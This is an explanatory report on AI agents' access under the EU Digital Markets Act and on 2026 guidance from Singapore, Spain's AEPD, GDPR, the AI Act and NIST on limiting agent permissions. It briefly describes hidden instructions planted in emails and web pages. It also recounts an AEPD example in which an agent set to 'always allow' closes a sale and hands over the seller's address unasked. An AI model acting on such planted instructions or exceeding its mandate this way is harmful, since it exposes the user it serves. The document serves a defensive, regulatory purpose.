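The Google decision may have made a compromise with Apple easier. In an earlier decision about iPhones and other companies' connected devices, the Commission held that a gatekeeper couldn't choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It also rejected the argument that companies are less trustworthy simply because they are outsiders. Wolters Kluwer finds this hard to reconcile with letting Google certify its own competitors, and thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents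 riskier than connected devices. If so, Apple could ask for a certification scheme too.

Talks have continued without a result. Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In November, Apple gave all app developers a way to connect their apps to Siri AI. This lets Siri AI use more apps but doesn't give other assistants more access to the iPhone (*Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*). Apple still has no date for releasing Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, according to Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses*.

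### Whether equal access has to be broad

Article 6(7) compares a rival's access with the gatekeeper's own but doesn't determine how much access either should have. Suppose Gemini can operate 100 apps on a phone and a rival can operate none. Google could make their access equal in three ways.

| Google's choice | Apps Gemini can operate | Apps the rival can operate |
|---|---|---|
| Give the rival Gemini's access | 100 | 100 |
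| Withdraw the feature from both | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude 30 banking and health apps for both | 70 | 70 |

Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google's Integration of Gemini* (2026) argues that Google could comply most easily by withdrawing Gemini's special access in the EU, because the Commission can in practice enforce only equal treatment. Apple has in effect done this with Siri AI. Regnier called that Apple's own decision, which suggests that a gatekeeper is allowed to withhold a feature from everyone.

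The Android decision, however, pushes Google towards broader access. It lists the features that rivals must be able to use and sets dates for them, and the Commission says rivals need a "deep level of access" to compete. The Commission doesn't say in its explanation whether Google could comply by removing a feature from Gemini. Google also has a commercial reason to keep Gemini's features, because they help Android phones compete with European iPhones that lack Siri AI. Removing them would take useful functions away from people who want them, including those who find apps hard to operate by hand.

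Narrowing access for every assistant would lose less. Google could, for example, allow screen automation only in apps that don't offer structured functions for the task, and require both Gemini and its rivals to ask the user before paying. The dinner assistant could still do everything it needs, but it would usually use functions that app developers had chosen to offer, so it would see less of the user's screen.

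Google would have to show that such limits were strictly necessary and give the Commission four weeks' notice. The limits would also restrict Gemini, so they would be more convincing as security measures than a rule that affected only competitors. The certification scheme already works partly this way, since its conditions apply to Gemini too.

EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing critical of the Commission and published before the final decision, recommended open access at the app level and certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deeper system access. The July decision is similar for the five features that may require a certificate, but it lets Google write the test and leaves ambient data open without certification. A public standard would reduce Google's power over its competitors, and requiring certification for continuous access to the microphone and screen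 would address the strongest part of Walker's objection.

Equal treatment gives Google little incentive to propose narrower access. Any limit it placed on rivals would also apply to Gemini and make it less capable, and the DMA doesn't require Google to reduce what Gemini can already do.

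## What regulators ask of an agent's scope

The Digital Markets Act does not specify how much access an agent should have. Several public bodies addressed that question in 2026, mostly in non-binding advice. The binding rules are mainly data protection laws, which apply to agents because agents read personal data.

### Singapore

On 6 November 2026, after Muse launched in Singapore, the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), its Government Technology Agency and IMDA published advice for people who use personal agents, under the title *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (CSA, 2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* describes its five steps:

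- Limit what the agent can access, by connecting only the necessary accounts and restricting access within each one where possible.
- Keep control of important actions. Users should start with read-only permissions where they can, and make the agent ask before it sends messages, deletes or shares files, or posts publicly.
- Find out how the provider uses and stores information, including whether it trains AI models on it.
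- Guard against scammers, who may hide instructions in emails, websites or calendar invitations.
- Consider the other people whose information the agent may read.

The agencies recommend keeping agents out of banking, government and healthcare accounts, and checking with an employer before connecting a work account. They also tell users not to share card details, passwords or one-time codes. Because an agent connected to an inbox may be able to read codes sent there, they suggest a separate email address for messages from sensitive accounts. Password reset links sent to that address would also be kept from the agent.

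CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* reports that the authorities advise users not to "rely solely on chat instructions" to limit an agent's actions, because agents may not follow them consistently. Users should set permissions in their apps instead.

Singapore's advice for organisations is also voluntary. IMDA wrote its governance framework for companies and public bodies that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes version 1.5, published on 20 May. This version recommends least privilege, and it recommends that organisations assess each use by the data and outside systems the agent can reach, its autonomy and the complexity of its task.

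The framework also recommends points where a person must step in. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the examples of permanently deleting data and a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as its median distance. The second is a useful addition to the usual list, which covers irreversible actions, because a long detour does little damage but suggests that something has gone wrong.

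In May, IMDA applied these ideas to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. According to The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026), IMDA advised against one "all-powerful" agent and preferred several narrow ones, for instance keeping scheduling separate from coding. Splitting the work helps only if the agents can't pass data to each other freely. IMDA also recommended giving agents their own digital identities instead of employees' logins, People Matters reported.

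Singapore has no AI-specific statute, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, but the country's Personal Data Protection Act binds developers whose systems collect, use or disclose personal data.

### Spain's advice to users

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published ten recommendations for users on 27 October 2026. Its *Asistentes y agentes de IA* says that telling an agent to "organise the dinner" amounts to giving it a free hand, and that the user should also specify whom it may write to, how much it may spend, what it must not touch and when it should stop and ask. Like the Singaporean agencies, the AEPD says that written limits guide an agent but don't replace permissions and confirmations.

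The AEPD recommends limiting an agent's access to one folder or calendar where the service allows it. If the service offers only the whole account, it advises users to consider whether the task justifies connecting it. This is more realistic than only telling people to restrict access, because Gmail, for example, has no permission for reading just a single conversation.

The Rule of Two, adapted for consumers, means that users should also avoid tasks that combine strangers' content, private information and the ability to act, such as "summarise my new emails and reply to all of them". If a task needs all three, the agent should ask before every outward action.

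Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, discourages choosing "always allow" unless the user really needs it and understands what it covers. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* recounts the AEPD's example of someone who asked an agent to sell an item and chose "always allow", expecting the agent to check before accepting an offer. The agent closed the deal and gave the buyer the seller's address, and the buyer arrived before the seller knew about the appointment.

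### What the GDPR means for access to an inbox

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding, and most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Two of its principles are especially relevant to agents. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation restricts the data to what those purposes require. A company that breaches these principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

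Suppose a company gives an agent standing access to an employee's work inbox to arrange dinners with clients. That purpose covers the clients' replies, but not a colleague's message about sick leave. If the company later used the agent to search the inbox for signs that the employee was looking for another job, that would be a new purpose, and the company would have to justify it separately and tell the people concerned beforehand.

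How long access lasts matters too. Between dinners, the agent has no reason to read anything. The GDPR also requires default settings that limit how much personal data a company collects, how long it keeps the data, and how accessible the data is. A permanently open connection to a whole mailbox can therefore be hard to justify, even if the agent has never opened the wrong message.

AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide for organisations, shows how data minimisation can change the way an agent does a task. An agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the list, but it would then process everyone else's data as well. It could instead ask the organiser about that one person. By the same logic, the dinner agent should retrieve only messages from the clients it invited.

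Using an agent is not in itself a problem under the GDPR. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, says that if an agent replaces the person who books an organisation's travel, and uses the same services through the organisation's own systems, the data processing stays the same. But if the agent sends personal data to another company's AI model, the organisation must inform the people affected. It must also decide whether the agent's long-term memory needs details of past customers.

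The guide also applies the Rule of Two to an agent that replies to email automatically. If the agent combines all three risky properties without supervision, the AEPD says the configuration "should not be allowed". The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity, so an agent could follow the rule and still read more personal data than it needs.

An organisation that buys its agent from someone else still has these duties. According to Infobae's *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos establece que publicar datos en Internet* (2026), standards approved in November by a network of Ibero-American data protection authorities hold that whoever uses another company's AI remains responsible for processing whose purposes and essential means they determine. Under the standards, merely endorsing an AI's proposal does not count as effective human intervention in an automated decision.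 An employee who approves every request without reading it would be an example.

The GDPR exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities, so someone who lets an agent read their own inbox to arrange a dinner with friends is usually exempt. The company that supplies the agent is not, so the GDPR still applies to its own handling of the friends' messages.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

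The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which refers to varying levels of autonomy, is broad enough to include agents, but the Act has no rules specifically about their permissions. It classifies most systems by what people use them for, not by which accounts they can open. An agent that filters job applications can therefore count as high-risk even if it reads only one folder, while an assistant that arranges dinners generally won't, even if it has access to an entire phone.

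The Act will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them. Deployers will have to assign that oversight to competent people. The ability to interrupt an agent is useful, but it doesn't limit what the agent can reach before someone intervenes. The Act also requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

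One part of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission consider a general-purpose model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. That assessment covers the model as a whole and doesn't determine which permissions a company should give one agent on one account.

### Standards work and security guidance

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing guidance on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority. The work began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper that NIST opened for comment in February. The paper drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, more respondents favoured adapting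 existing standards for agents than creating new ones.

NIST followed on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a log that the agent can't alter. Preventing a confused deputy attack requires combining several of these measures, including traceable delegation, least privilege and access decisions made by predictable rules.

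The principles cover both consumer products and business systems, but NIST accepts that current standards and technology can't fully meet all of them. It plans to run demonstrations and then publish a detailed practice guide. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, has also warned about "consent exhaustion", which narrower permissions would cause if agents had to constantly ask users for approval.

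National cyber agencies have mainly addressed their guidance to organisations, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners did in their joint guidance. NIST and two US security agencies have separately issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices don't set permissions for agents in everyday use.

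In China, the Personal Information Protection Law applies to companies that process personal data through agents. They may collect only the minimum needed for their purpose, and they must get separate consent for sensitive information, including medical records and financial accounts. The more detailed limits on the Doubao agent came from ByteDance and the operators of apps that blocked it.

### How the rules compare

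| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Who is expected to act | Limits on an agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's advisory, from CSA and others | Advice | Users | No banking, government or healthcare accounts; read-only access first; approval for significant actions |
| Singapore's framework, from IMDA | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Least privilege; human checkpoints |
| AEPD's ten recommendations | Advice | Users | Minimum access; confirmation before important actions; no standing approval without a real need |
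| GDPR | Binding | Mainly the controller, often the deployer or provider | Only the data a specified purpose requires |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Providers and deployers, mainly of high-risk systems | Human oversight, but no list of permissions |
| NIST's ten principles | Voluntary | Organisations that build or deploy agents, and standards bodies | Minimal, temporary and revocable access; a separate identity |
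| Joint guidance from six cyber agencies | Advice | Organisations that deploy agents | Narrow permissions, with regular review |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Binding | Companies that decide how to process personal data | The smallest necessary collection; separate consent for sensitive data |

The most specific limits are in documents with no legal force. Breaking the binding laws can lead to penalties, but an authority or court must decide what "necessary" means for a particular agent. Under these rules, the services that agents connect to have few duties beyond protecting the personal data they hold. None of the rules requires an email provider to offer a permission limited to reading one conversation, although without it neither users nor companies can easily follow the non-binding advice.

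### Whether users can carry the responsibility

Advice to users can shift responsibility onto the people least able to judge the risk. Singapore's advisory tells users to find out which companies receive their data, how long each keeps it and what happens after they disconnect an account, and to watch an agent while it browses. But IMDA's own framework says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. A person with one agent has less to watch than a company does, but many people use an agent to avoid having to supervise the work.

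The agencies also tell users that they remain responsible for their agents' actions and may be liable, depending on the circumstances and the law. Although the advisory doesn't create that liability, a company could cite it after a loss to argue that the customer had ignored official advice, much as US banks now use their terms to assign the risk to customers.

Advice to users is still useful because governments can publish it within weeks of a product's launch, whereas legislation takes years, and because only the user knows which email address receives their bank's security codes. Keeping an agent out of a bank account is also a simple rule that users can follow without understanding prompt injection. The advice is weak where it depends on settings that the user can't inspect or that the provider hasn't built.

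The AEPD accepts much of the objection. It says that responsibility can't rest on users alone, and that providers should supply understandable permissions that distinguish reading from acting, adjustable confirmations, a record of the agent's actions and an immediate way to stop it. Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, suggests that companies use this list when choosing a product. Consumers have no comparable bargaining power, and the list is only a recommendation. But the AEPD also enforces the GDPR in Spain, so where a provider is the controller, the AEPD could challenge default settings that expose more personal data than the service needs.

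### Whether any of them bans agents from a class of systems

None of these laws or documents forbids agents from entering a whole class of systems, such as banks or hospitals. Singapore's warning about banking, government and healthcare accounts comes closest, but it is advice to users and doesn't bind the banks or the agents' developers. The AEPD objects to unsupervised email agents because of the combination of access they have, so the same agent could use the same inbox if supervised.

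The EU's AI Act bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A hospital could therefore break the law by letting an agent decide on its own who receives treatment, but not merely by giving an agent access to its appointment system.

Companies have imposed the firmest exclusions so far. JPMorgan Chase bars outside agents from signing in as its customers, and ByteDance restricts Doubao's use of an entire category of financial apps. Either company can change its policy without a regulator's approval.
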